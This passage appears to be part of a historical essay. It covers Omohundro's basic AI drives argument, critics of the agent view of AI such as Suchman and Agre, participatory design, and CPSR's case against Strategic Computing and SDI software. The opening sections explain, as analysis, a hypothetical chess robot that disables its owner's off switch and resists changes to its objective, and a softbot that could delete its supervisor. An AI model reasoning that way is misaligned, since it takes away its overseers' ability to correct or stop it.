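Suppose a robot's only objective is to play as many games of chess as possible. It plays ten a day and would last another 100 days, but its owner plans to switch it off tonight. If it lets her, it plays no more games, whereas disabling the switch would take half a day and leave time for 995. Even with a 1% chance of success, trying would yield about ten games on average. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds the case of someone who wants the robot to play checkers too. If that would halve the number of chess games it plays, resisting would serve its current objective better. It might accept the change if the alternative was being switched off, since it would still play 500 games.

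Omohundro also used a stronger premise from economics. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*), the average over outcomes *o* weighted by their probability. An agent that does not behave as if it follows some such rule can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could pay to travel in circles for ever. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems would remove such inconsistencies. This conclusion is less secure than the five steps, because removing an inconsistency may take more resources than it would ever waste. The chess robot argument does not depend on it, since the robot only has to prefer more games to fewer.

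Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily explains the argument to friends, while very clever adults dispute it loudly. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University project's blog, makes one of the better objections to the second step. It points out that a chess program searches positions on a board, and unplugging the computer is not a position, so more computing power would never bring it into the search. This is correct about chess programs, but the objection doesn't cover a softbot that can delete files, because the files might include its own program or the one that supervises it. Whether the objection applies therefore depends largely on what a system can act on and what it can represent.

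The third step, which is qualified by "most", has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Omohundro discussed others, including a system that changes its own objective to make a threat of retaliation credible. He called the tendencies "drives" because they are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, which leaves open how hard it would be to counteract them. He was pessimistic, and argued in 2008, without experimental evidence, that a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

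### Two descriptions of the same machine

The table compares the agent description with the critics' approach.

| | AI as a social artifact | AI as a goal-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit studied | The program with its builders, users and funders | The system, its objective and its possible actions |
| Cause of harm | Mistaken assumptions about people's work, or the interests of those who pay | An objective that differs from what people want, pursued competently |
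| Time horizon | Systems already in use or under construction | From the next order to machines that nobody has built |
| Remedy | Change the design process, the institution or who makes the decisions | Change the objective, constrain the actions or keep the power to stop the machine |

Many cases fit both descriptions. Weld and Etzioni would have the pothole robot protect the state of the highway. A sociologist might ask who sent a robot to do a road crew's job with nobody to check the result. Either approach could have kept the oil off the road. The descriptions conflict when people use one to dismiss the other, or to decide which dangers deserve money and attention.

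The main objection to the agent description is that it leaves out what any real system depends on. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024 for work on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. They kept 81 of the 233 items they found, after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. Almost none discussed the material, economic or political conditions of AI, such as chips, investment and ownership. The papers mostly treated AI as a stand-alone "autonomous agent" whose abilities keep growing. Many also relied on consciousness or sentience, and one expected an AI to develop motivations once it became aware of its own mortality.

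Bareis and colleagues argue that these omissions make catastrophe seem more plausible than it is and draw regulators away from present harms. They found a few exceptions. For example, Thorstad argued that shortages of resources and the laws of physics would limit AI's growth. Leggett applied the agent description to the institutions that the other papers left out, describing the corporate market as a machine with a single overarching goal, a return on capital.

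The objection is strongest against forecasts such as Vinge's, whose dates depended on decades of hardware progress that people had to fund. It is weaker against the instrumental-goals argument, which concerns what follows if a system has certain abilities. The system need not be conscious, and the chess robot protects its switch without fearing death. The sample also limits the finding, because the reviewers left out the blogs and books that they acknowledge dominate the debate.

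More recently, defenders of the agent description have replied that companies now deliberately build and sell AI systems as agents. A customer gives such a product an objective and access to software, and it carries out many steps by itself, so saying that it has a goal describes what the customer bought. "Agent" is also a marketing term, as "planning" was in Agre's day, and the label does not prove that the objective will predict what the product does, though a buyer can test whether it does.

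The reply leaves open the reviewers' questions about ownership and infrastructure. An agent runs on somebody's computers, and the people who deploy it choose which files and programs it can reach. Those choices help determine whether the second step of Omohundro's argument applies to it, including whether it can reach its own off switch.

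## Where did the critics work and publish?

Several critics worked among the people who built computers, at Xerox, at MIT or in a university computing department, while others held posts in sociology. The standards for good work differed greatly between these places, which affected what became of the criticism.

### Xerox PARC

Xerox opened PARC in 1970. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future*, its research was not tied, even loosely, to the company's existing products. Pentagon money dominated computer science, but Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, report that people knew PARC as a place to work without pressure to apply for DARPA funds. Some PARC projects had roots in research that DARPA had paid for, but a critic's salary there did not depend on the agency that paid for most AI. When some of the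 staff began organising against nuclear weapons in 1981, managers neither supported nor threatened them.

Six anthropology students from Berkeley came to PARC as summer interns in 1976. Szymanski and Whalen, in *Work Practice Analysis at Xerox*, give much of the credit for what followed to John Seely Brown, a computer scientist who arrived in 1978. At his job interview, Brown asked Xerox's chief scientist why he had two telephones on his desk. The chief scientist asked who could possibly use the fancier one. He did his real work on the plain one. According to MIT Technology Review, Xerox had a commercial reason to hire anthropologists, because it made its money from the flow of information through offices.

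Suchman was originally interested in power. In an interview published as *I have, more than ever, a sense of the immovability of these institutions* (Suchman, 2000), she recalls that anthropologists at Berkeley had begun to talk about "studying up", which meant studying powerful institutions instead of the people they governed. She planned to study everyday life inside a large corporation. At PARC, however, she met computer scientists who were modelling office procedures as though clerks already worked like programs. She decided to test this assumption on the most routine office work she could find, and chose PARC's own accounting office.

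The clerks there worked from rules that mostly described what a finished expense file should look like, because an auditor might pull any file. The rules didn't list the steps for producing one, so for each business trip a clerk had to work out how to put together a file that would satisfy the auditor. The supervisor was especially good at this, and could often tell a caller how to do what they wanted within the policy. Suchman concluded that following a procedure takes judgement even when nothing unusual happens.

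PARC's office-automation researchers welcomed this conclusion. If office work depended on knowledge, the criticism of one kind of automation gave them a good reason to attempt a more ambitious kind, with programs that represented that knowledge.

Suchman's later projects were larger. With a grant from the Steelcase Corporation, she and her colleagues spent about three years studying ground operations at San Jose airport. In a law firm, she compared a lawyer with a temporary worker who coded documents for a database. The lawyer relied on many mundane tricks, and the temporary worker had to reason about the case. She suspected that the firm could have given the temporary worker more of the lawyer's work, and that stereotypes helped keep the two jobs separate. This idea was close to her original interest in power, but she could also present it as advice on running the firm efficiently.

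In 1989 Suchman started a research group at PARC that included anthropologists and computer scientists. One of its projects built an electronic archive for engineers designing a bridge for California's transport department, an important Xerox customer. By 1999 the archive held about 2,000 documents. Suchman valued building prototypes because it forced the group to deal with problems that, as a critic, you could "just wave your hands about". But the company gave researchers little credit for the extra work of making a prototype usable. Product managers got excited about projects and then disappeared, often because they had been reassigned.

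### Unions and two new conferences

In Scandinavia, trade unions also wanted this kind of research. Lundin (2011), in *Designing Democracy*, traces it to Kristen Nygaard, a Norwegian computer scientist who had earlier worked for his country's defence research agency. In the early 1970s Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union to study planning and data processing from the employees' point of view. The Danish project DUE and the Swedish project DEMOS followed. DEMOS worked with staff at a newspaper, a repair shop, a warehouse and a steel mill.

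UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1986, was more ambitious. Unions had usually bargained over the effects of machines that employers had already chosen, but in UTOPIA graphic workers and computer scientists tried to develop their own, starting with text and image processing for newspapers. Only about fifteen people took part, but the unions behind them represented some 120,000 printers, typographers and other skilled workers. Much of the money came from the Swedish Center for Working Life, which the state financed through a tax on employers' wage bills. The centre's statutes required "action research", in which the results depend heavily on what the people being studied decide to do, so a researcher there could not simply watch and write a critique.

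In 1983 the UTOPIA project published a list of what workers should demand of new technology, which unions then used in negotiations. The project didn't create the new Scandinavian way of developing technology that its researchers had hoped for, and they blamed a lack of cooperation among the unions. Lundin cites an observer who found in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations much more often than those in English-speaking countries. I doubt UTOPIA deserves much of the credit, because Sweden also had very strong unions and a 1976 law that gave employees a say in company decisions.

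Suchman saw the Scandinavian work as a way to stop being only a critic and have "a proactive alternative agenda". She and others took it up at two new American conferences.

The first conference on computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how groups work through computers, met in Austin, Texas, in December 1986. Krasner, in *CSCW '86 Conference Summary Report*, counts about 300 people, 200 of them from industry. PARC was the most heavily represented institution. dblp's *CSCW 1986* lists two papers Suchman co-wrote, a paper by Winograd on language and action, and another by Julian Orr on how people diagnose faults by telling each other stories. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence was one of the cooperating societies, and its magazine printed Krasner's report, so AI researchers could easily find out about this work.

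Some attendees at the Austin conference wished that "real workers" from big companies had been there, and several complained that there was too little controversy. Krasner, who chaired it, wondered whether the participants had been too cooperative, and noted that nobody had discussed subjects such as hostile environments and conflict resolution.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility sponsored the Participatory Design Conference, which met in Seattle in the spring of 1990 with Suchman as programme chair. Participatory design means that the people who will use a system help to design it. In the group's *PDC '90 Participatory Design Conference Proceedings* (1990), the organisers reject the idea that computers should automate workers' skills, and describe users as the experts on their own work and designers as technical consultants. Ellen Bravo of 9to5, an association of working women,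 spoke about the hazards of leaving users out. Benedicte Due-Thomsen of Copenhagen University ran a workshop in which women considered whether they could imagine themselves as the designers or users that three theories of design assumed.

The organisers also wanted to know whether the method would work for off-the-shelf products. This is hard to answer because a word processor may have millions of users who have never met, unlike a printing works, which has a definite staff who can join a project. Companies were still interested. Xerox PARC helped to fund the next conference, according to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility's *PDC'92* (1992). In 1994 Morten Kyng, a Danish computer scientist who had taken part in the Scandinavian work, gave the opening keynote, titled "From subversion to hype" (Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, 1994).

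These conferences made the criticism more useful to people who had no particular interest in AI. Suchman's argument about plans challenged AI's theory of action, but designers could also take practical advice from it without having any opinion about the theory. A photocopier company, for example, could watch people working before automating anything and leave them room for judgement.

HCI was a growing field that could use the advice, but leaving it to a separate field had a drawback. Phoebe Sengers, who worked on both AI and cultural theory, complains in a footnote to *Practices for a Machine Culture* (1999) that the more interesting social and cultural work in HCI was "ghettoized there". Sengers thought other computer scientists took the existence of specialists as a reason to concentrate on other things. This is one insider's impression, but it fits what happened to Suchman's book. A planning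 researcher who heard that it was about making photocopiers easier to use could reasonably have left it to HCI specialists.

### Sociology departments and journals

University sociologists were expected to say something new about knowledge, institutions or technology, not to produce a better office system, and AI was often just their example. At Brunel, Woolgar and Michael Lynch supervised Janet Vaux's doctoral thesis on how people explained AI to different audiences. Companies that sold AI in the 1980s later complained that hype had damaged their market. Vaux (1999) found in *Social and Epistemological Bases of Technology Transfer* that disclaimers of hype had always been part of the marketing. This finding would have helped buyers to be suspicious of a modest sales pitch, but programmers could not have used it to build anything.

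The journal *Social Studies of Science* was for readers who already cared about how people produce knowledge, so Forsythe and Fleck did not have to persuade anyone there that their dispute mattered to AI. Feminist critics such as Forsythe and Adam had no single place to work or publish. They wrote about whose knowledge and labour AI researchers overlooked, a subject that would have been hard to turn into a product.

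*AI & Society* was aimed at a more mixed readership and grew out of British discussions about technology and skilled work. In 1983 a centre in Brighton held a conference called Artificial Intelligence for Society, chaired by the philosopher Michael Dummett and the AI researcher Margaret Boden. Somebody there proposed a humanistic forum on AI as an alternative to treating thought as computation. *Machines calculate, humans make judgements* describes the conference as a response to concerns about autonomous AI systems. If so, the conference shared a subject with AI-risk writing. But that description is a much later recollection, and in 1983 "autonomous" may have meant little more than that a machine did a job without its former operator. The journal began in 1987, and UCLouvain's *A I & Society* gives its subtitle as "the journal of human-centered systems and machine intelligence".

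### A critic inside an AI laboratory

Agre's account of his time at MIT is the best evidence of how AI researchers received criticism from someone in their own field. A Hertz Foundation fellowship supported his first five years of graduate study. The founder of the car-rental company had endowed the foundation to support military research, and scientists from the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory largely ran the programme. Students had to sit through lunchtime speeches by Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, but the foundation knowingly gave fellowships to several opponents of militarism. Agre found MIT tolerant too, because students whom its AI laboratory considered smart could pursue very odd ideas.

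At first Agre couldn't think of anything new. Every topic he tried seemed to lead back to a few technical solutions that somebody had already published. So he began writing down small episodes from his daily life, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit while he washed up. After a couple of years, the idea that people get through the day by making and executing plans seemed absurd to him.

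Agre then went looking for people who could tell him what was wrong with AI, including Suchman and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. They sent him to Heidegger and Garfinkel, whose books he found impenetrable because he read them as specifications for a mechanism, the only way he knew how to read. He made progress when he stopped translating and learned their vocabulary as he would a foreign language. His AI colleagues had not done this, and he admits he caused bad will by forcing Heidegger on them.

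He describes several ways in which his colleagues turned criticism aside:

- They assumed that a critic, however scholarly, had failed to understand some basic point.
- They told him not to criticise other people's work, except by showing that his own system performed better on some problem.
- They asked what his alternative was, and expected the answer to be a program.
- When he produced a program, they could redescribe it in the old vocabulary and call it nothing new.

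These responses reflected a shared idea of what counted as a result. AI researchers expected a project to end in a working system whose methods looked original and widely applicable. They saw a field study or a conceptual argument as, at best, a preliminary to such a system. Agre thought this rule would keep many valuable criticisms from ever being published.

Agre and his fellow student David Chapman tried to answer by writing programs. Chapman wrote Pengi, with some help from Agre. It played a video game by choosing what to do at each moment, without making a plan first. But it used a view of the whole screen from above, which no creature inside the game would have, so it kept some of the assumptions Agre and Chapman had hoped to escape. Agre later granted that the sceptics were partly right to find nothing radically new in such work. He and Winograd exchanged articles in which each argued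 that the other's alternative was less technically novel than it sounded.

The demand for a working program was partly justified because it kept people from winning arguments by being vague. Suchman came to value building things for much the same reason. But the demand was a poor test of Agre's main claim, which was about people. Neither a program that plays a game without planning nor one that plans successfully can show how people wash dishes. The demand also favored critics who could program, and most anthropologists could not.

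Agre eventually felt that he had said everything he could say in computer programs, and he became a social scientist. He thought few of his former colleagues had learned that a habit of speech can carry assumptions nobody chose, so they tended to hear criticism of the field's language as an accusation of dishonesty. His account is based on his memory of a single laboratory and was written after he had left, but he describes his own failures in it and says he was well treated.

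### Where the other side worked

The early machine ethicists' work fit AI's idea of a result more easily than the critics' work did. Weld and Etzioni presented their safety constraints in 1994 at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's national conference, where Agre and Chapman had presented Pengi in 1987. Weld and Etzioni's proposal was about harm, but it was also a method for improving a planner, with definitions and an algorithm, so a reviewer could judge it without reading any sociology. The same association hosted a symposium on machine ethics in 2005. Philosophers such as Moor and Allen could contribute by drawing a distinction or refuting an argument, without doing fieldwork or writing a program.

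The writers on AI risk depended less on universities. In the 1990s and early 2000s, much of their discussion took place on mailing lists, such as the Extropians' list and Yudkowsky's own SL4. Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute, relied on donations. On mailing lists, people could discuss machines far more capable than humans, a subject no university department would have funded in 2001. They also had no referees to point out literature they had missed. The lack of referees may partly explain why early AI-risk writing so rarely mentions sociologists of technology, although it does not explain why academic machine ethicists overlooked them.

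The evidence from citations is thin. In *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Lindgren and Holmström express surprise that many technically minded AI researchers ignore decades of social science on technology. They also criticise social scientists for being slow to study AI. Their comment on AI researchers is an informed opinion about the field in general, not a count of citations. On the critics' side, Agre's 1997 chapter cites Collins, Edwards, Winograd and Weizenbaum, but not Good, Vinge, Moor, or Weld and Etzioni. The omissions are not surprising, because the chapter is about how to reform AI research and several of the people left out had written very little relevant to that.

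The bibliographies of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's collection *Machine Ethics* (2011) and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) are the obvious places to check whether the founders of machine ethics and AI risk cited the critics. But a critic's name alone would not show that they had engaged with the criticism, since Winograd, for instance, might be cited only for his program SHRDLU. Agre knew this problem from experience. Other researchers cited the Pengi paper extensively, and he thought one reason was that it happened to suit the Pentagon's new interest in battlefield robots.

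## What did Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility argue against military AI and Star Wars?

While Suchman was studying photocopiers at PARC, she also helped run a campaign against the use of computers in nuclear war. It began in 1981 as an internal mailing list. Severo Ornstein, one of the founders, had started his career on SAGE, a computerised air-defence system for the US military. Researchers and graduate students from Stanford joined the discussions, and in the summer of 1982 the group named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR).

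Finn and DuPont report that CPSR copied Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members opposed nuclear war as doctors and organised in local chapters. CPSR registered as a non-profit early in 1983, with guidelines that made education its main work and ruled out lobbying for particular laws. Smith was its president and Suchman was a co-director in Palo Alto. In an early newspaper advertisement, CPSR warned that a computer failure or human error could "accidentally trigger a nuclear war".

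Two government programmes soon gave them something more definite to oppose. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly called Star Wars, a search for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". In October DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing, its military AI programme. The two were easy to confuse. According to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, named both, although the people who ran Strategic Computing insisted it had nothing to do with SDI.

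CPSR criticised Strategic Computing over what anyone should trust AI to decide, and SDI over whether anyone could write one enormous program and know that it would work.

### The assessment of Strategic Computing

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) put the cost of the program's first five years at about $600 million and planned three military applications. The army would get a vehicle that could navigate on its own, and the air force a "pilot's associate" to help pilots overloaded with information. The navy would get a battle-management system that could forecast events, suggest what to do and explain its reasons.

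DARPA wanted AI because ordinary programs could not handle unexpected situations. Its planners cited a radar, used in a recent conflict, that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side had the same radar and learned to defeat it by flying aircraft in groups of four that split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers at home needed several days to fix the software and get it to the field. DARPA hoped that more adaptive machines could handle such tricks by themselves.

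Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published their reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1984. Communications of the ACM carried a version in February 1985, which the magazine Computers and People (1985) then reprinted. They objected to relying on automated decisions in critical military situations. They wrote that they did not oppose military projects as such or question the importance of AI.

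They thought DARPA's reasoning went in a circle. Battles have become so fast that commanders need computers. Computers cannot handle the uncertainty, so commanders need people. But people cannot keep up either, so commanders need better computers. The three authors suggested that there might be no way to make reliable decisions in such conditions, "with computers or with humans". Their argument had roughly five steps:

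1. Any computer system, with or without AI, responds appropriately only in a limited range of situations.
2. War keeps producing situations outside that range, as DARPA itself emphasised.
3. So far, people with judgement and common sense have caught the machines' mistakes, because they had time to.
4. Faster and more automatic weapons take away that time, and nobody can undo a nuclear attack.
5. Computers should therefore not make decisions that could have devastating consequences.

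The evidence for the third step was a list of false alarms from missile-warning systems. A rising moon set off one, and a flock of geese set off another. A failing chip put random numbers into a message about how many missiles were incoming. An operator mounted a training tape on the wrong drive, and the system reacted to a simulated attack as though it were real. People recognized each alarm as false in time.

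To explain what those people had and the machines lacked, the authors used the example of directing a friend to your house. You don't mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tires, because your friend will know what to do about them. Nobody can list in advance all the knowledge that might matter on the way. The authors thought this would defeat any attempt to write common sense down as rules.

They also quoted an exchange from April 1984, when Cooper and two other officials told senators that a computer might have to decide when to fire a space-based laser. Senator Joseph Biden asked them to suppose that the president made a mistake. Cooper interrupted to ask why, and said, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that this had convinced him he did not want Cooper running the program. The laser was part of SDI, not Strategic Computing, but the exchange showed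 how much Cooper, the head of DARPA, expected of computers.

The claim about common sense was a prediction about AI research, and the rest of the argument would largely hold even if that prediction proved wrong. A machine with better judgement than a tired officer could still meet something that neither its designers nor its training had prepared it for. The lack of time is more important. A better program might recognise the moon and the geese, but the next false alarm would probably have some other cause, and an enemy would keep looking for tricks against the program, as the pilots in DARPA's own example had done.

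Mark Stefik, an AI researcher who also worked at PARC, defended the programme in *Strategic computing at DARPA* (1985). He judged it ambitious, perhaps overscheduled and not always well defined, "but basically sound". DARPA's budget gives this view some support. Of the $295 million planned for the first three years, $159 million was for the underlying technology and only $48 million was for the military applications, which suggests that Strategic Computing was mainly a research programme. That is a good answer to anyone who thought the money would be wasted, but Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had said that the underlying technology did not worry them. They had also complained that DARPA meant to hold researchers to military goals and strict timetables, and Stefik partly conceded this when he said the programme might be overscheduled.

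Besides losing its autonomous vehicle, Strategic Computing kept changing its goals until it disappeared, after about 1990, into a larger effort on supercomputers and networks, according to *Computer technology*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The reviewer thinks it would be misleading to call the programme a failure. Strategic Computing didn't test CPSR's warning, because none of its machines took over the kind of decision that worried CPSR.

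### Why Parnas did not trust the software for SDI

David Parnas was an awkward critic for the Pentagon because he did not object to weapons. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and consulted for the navy. In 1985 the SDI office put him on a panel on computing for battle management, the software that would detect missiles, assign weapons to them and check the results. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter. The New York Times (1985) quoted his view that scientists and engineers had a duty to tell the president they had "no technological magic" to offer.

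Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. A steel beam bends slightly more under a slightly heavier load, so engineers can calculate what it will do between the loads they have tested. Software lacks this continuity, so a program that correctly tracks 11 aircraft, and 13, might still fail with 12.

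Engineers can deal with this in a simple device by testing every possible state, but a large program has far too many states to test. If its behaviour depends on 60 independent yes-or-no conditions, there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, and testing a million per second would take more than 36,000 years.

Parnas thought that software was usable only because programmers expect to make errors and then correct them. Companies release a program once the rate at which they find new errors is low enough for managers to accept, and users then find more. The navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile defence would have to work the first time anyone used it, in much more difficult conditions.

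| Condition of the battle | Effect on the software |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows exactly what the enemy's missiles and decoys will be like | The program has to recognise targets from assumptions that may be wrong |
| The attack may destroy sensors, weapons and communication links | Methods for tolerating failures work best when failures are rare, predictable and independent |
| Nobody can stage a realistic test | Every large system so far has needed such tests |
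| The fighting is over in an hour or so | Programmers have no time to correct errors |
| Deadlines are absolute, but the amount of computing is unknown | Designers cannot plan for the worst case |
| Many weapons and sensors have their own software, which keeps changing | Errors increase with size and with the number of parts that change separately |

Parnas then considered four kinds of research that might make the project feasible. The first was his own field, software engineering. Since 1977 he had been rewriting a navy aircraft program to show that the best academic methods worked on real software. The rewrite was supposed to take two to four years and was still unfinished. He had found that good methods reduce errors but do not eliminate them, and that they depend on experience with similar systems. Nobody had such experience for SDI. "I am not a modest man," he wrote, but he admitted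 that he could not build the system himself even with all the resources he wanted.

Parnas distinguished two meanings of "AI". One was any program that solved a problem that had previously needed human intelligence. He had seen excellent work of this kind, but each program used methods specific to its problem, and he found no general technique to borrow for missile defence.

Others used "AI" to mean expert systems and similar rule-based programs, which Parnas thought were dangerous. Their builders add a rule whenever they find a case that the old rules don't cover, so nobody can predict when the program will fail. Every discussion of expert systems cited the same success, DEC's XCON, and he had read that it was now a maintenance nightmare. Knowledge engineers also build these systems by interviewing human experts, and SDI needed expertise that no person had, because nobody could reliably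 tell warheads from decoys by looking at objects in space.

Parnas also expected little from automatic programming, in which a computer turns a specification, an explicit statement of what a system is supposed to do, into a program. Nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI.

Without a specification, there could also be no program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Researchers have since verified much larger programs, and in 2009 an Australian group published a proof for an operating system core of about 8,700 lines. But verifying a program of any size still requires a specification. A proof shows only that the program matches that specification, which may itself contain mistakes, as Smith argued in 1985 in "The Limits of Correctness".

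Several people had told Parnas that the software was impossible but that SDI should continue because it would fund good research. He thought the Defense Department was bad at choosing software research, and pointed out that every member of the panel stood to profit if the project continued.

### The defenders' replies

In the autumn of 1985, CPSR's Boston chapter held a debate at MIT on whether anyone could meet the computing requirements of SDI. Parnas and Weizenbaum, who had written DOCTOR, argued against the project. According to Bowyer (2002), their opponents were Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel that Parnas had left, and Charles Seitz, who designed parallel computers.

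In *Video Review*, Bowyer summarises both sides of the argument. Parnas argued that Star Wars would weaken the United States, since nobody could know it would work when needed. Weizenbaum argued that nobody can write software for a system without knowing its specification in advance. Seitz replied that everything depended on how the designers arranged the system, and Cohen suggested that its size might even be an advantage.

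The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) explained this reply. The panel concluded that the software could be built with technology that could exist in several years, but it harshly criticized the designs contractors had shown it. The contractors had chosen the weapons and sensors first, then treated the software as an accessory that would account for less than 5% of the cost. The panel wanted small groups of satellites that could fight largely on their own. Closer coordination would keep two satellites from shooting at the same missile, but the panel estimated that it would improve performance by only about 20%, and it would make the system much harder to test.

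The panel argued that with loosely connected groups, engineers could test a part and infer how the whole would perform. People already did this with offensive missiles. If a missile had been on target in 16 of 20 tests, they could estimate how well the entire force would do without launching all of it.

This is a serious answer to Parnas's point about testing, but it depends on the parts failing independently. Suppose each of 1,000 satellites has an 80% chance of destroying the missile assigned to it. If their failures are independent, they will almost certainly destroy between 750 and 850 missiles, and testing some of them is enough to predict this. But if all 1,000 run the same program, a decoy that fools one may fool them all, and the total could be close to zero. The panel itself cited the variety of American nuclear forces as a reason for confidence in them, but a fleet of similar satellites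 would lack that variety.

The panel also conceded that the software was certain to contain errors, that nobody could test it at full scale without a war, and that neither AI nor program verification would be enough by itself.

John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given AI its name, was less conciliatory. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), a file of working notes, he named Parnas and CPSR and disputed that anyone had shown the software to be impossible. He thought programmers could test it in simulated battles harder than any real one, and could prove parts of it correct. By early August he had drafted his *Statement on SDI* (1985), where he wrote that no principle of computer science limits how many correct lines of code people can write. He feared that his colleagues had exaggerated the relevance of their technical knowledge to support a political cause.

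McCarthy's favourite example was the software that ran AT&T's telephone exchanges. His July notes put its size at about 10 million instructions, and the August draft put it at nearly 50 million lines. He said it had worked when AT&T turned it on, without a complete test. A contributor to the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an online forum, found the comparison hilarious. He had a friend at Bell whose stories about the network's failures, with punchlines such as "Whooops, there went New York City!", could fill an evening.

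That is only an anecdote, but the comparison is weak for the more basic reason that AT&T could correct faults as its exchanges handled real calls every day, and its customers were not trying to destroy the exchanges. CPSR evidently thought the example needed an answer. The Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019) lists a folder called "Why communications systems are not like SDI".

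McCarthy made a better argument in a single line of his notes, that a defence does not have to be perfect to deter an attack. The panel likewise expected the first deployments only to make Soviet planners less sure of success. Parnas's case was very strong against Reagan's stated aim of making nuclear missiles obsolete, and neither McCarthy nor the panel showed how anyone could have had enough confidence in such a system before using it. Parnas's case was weaker against a defence that let some missiles through. Whether such a defence would have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars depended on how the Soviets would behave, and programmers had no special authority on that.

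In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found a significant probability that software problems would make the SDI defence fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* reports this finding and disputes it. The government spent about $22 billion on SDI over eight years, but as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, nobody ever built the system, so its software never faced the test that Parnas said it would fail. The much smaller missile defences that the United States has since deployed do not show whether Parnas was right, because they are meant to stop a few missiles and not a full Soviet attack.

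### Malfunction, not machine goals

Like the writers on AI risk, the critics of AI worried about catastrophe, as well as about offices, jobs and other everyday matters. CPSR's founders were trying to prevent a nuclear war ten years before Vinge predicted the end of the human era.

But CPSR expected catastrophe to come from unreliable machines. The causes it listed were a flock of geese, a bad chip and a tape on the wrong drive, and none involved a machine with its own objective. Wiener's war-game machine, by contrast, was dangerous because it was good at winning by the wrong rules, and Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it works perfectly.

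The difference affects what an engineer should do. Making a warning system better at its job would reduce the danger from geese, but the same improvement to Wiener's machine would increase the danger unless somebody also corrected the rules. The two worries do lead to some of the same advice. Wiener and CPSR both thought that speed was a large part of the problem, and both wanted people to be able to step in before it was too late. An AI-risk writer in the 1990s could have borrowed CPSR's examples of how little time people would have, but would have found little in them about why a machine that worked properly might resist being stopped.

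### Wrong, or merely impossible?

The members of CPSR disagreed about whether to argue that building such weapons was wrong or that the computers would not work. According to Finn and DuPont, Suchman often led these discussions, and Smith strongly favoured the technical argument. CPSR's early public statements mostly made the technical argument too.

CPSR had good reasons to argue on technical rather than moral grounds. Plenty of groups already made the moral case against the arms race, and computer scientists had no special moral authority, but they did know more about how programs fail. The technical argument also brought in allies such as Parnas, whose reports CPSR circulated although he did not share all of its objections. Speaking out still took some courage. A major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost career opportunities because the military funded so much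 computer science.

The technical argument also had weaknesses. It gives no reason to oppose a weapon that works, so anyone who relies on it may need a new argument when the engineering improves. It also exposed CPSR to McCarthy's accusation that it was presenting politics as computer science. The accusation was partly fair, because many members would have opposed even a reliable nuclear weapon, but their motive did not make the argument wrong. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman were also open about their politics, and ended their assessment by calling the arms race "a profoundly human political problem".

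McCarthy's *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), a short draft from December of that year, proposed an organisation that would look for ways to improve society with computers and campaign for them. The draft does not mention the existing group of that name, which had its office a few miles from his university, but he had probably heard of it. He thought organisations used computers mainly to do their old work more cheaply, and that public bodies were especially complacent. His first suggestion was a database that would expose people with bogus medical and legal degrees. To catch impostors, it would record each person's age, sex, eye colour and maybe fingerprints.

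### From missiles to civil liberties

By then the real CPSR was also becoming interested in databases, from the opposite side. In 1988 it reported on the FBI's plans for its national crime database, which included tracking people who had not been charged with any crime. It argued, much as it had against SDI, that the system would be unreliable and could pick out the wrong people. The FBI dropped the tracking proposal, and the report got public credit for the decision.

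CPSR was largest in 1988–89, with 21 chapters and 3,100 members. Then the Cold War ended and foundation grants became scarce. Membership fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. In 1990 CPSR received $275,000 for work on civil liberties, the largest gift in its history, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. This new organisation campaigned for freedom online, and its founders included the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the former Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow. The gift probably saved CPSR from collapse, but it also sped up a shift towards this work that several of CPSR's own founders disliked.

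At a retreat in 1991, CPSR members discussed what the organisation was now for. Winograd wrote beforehand that lawyers were doing most of the civil-liberties work and that their arguments were not technical. He suggested splitting CPSR in two. Ornstein agreed that computing expertise did not qualify members to comment on most of these questions. They were applying the rule Smith had favoured in the campaign against SDI, that computer professionals should speak about what they know. Suchman observed that people alternately called CPSR's course "drift" and "development".

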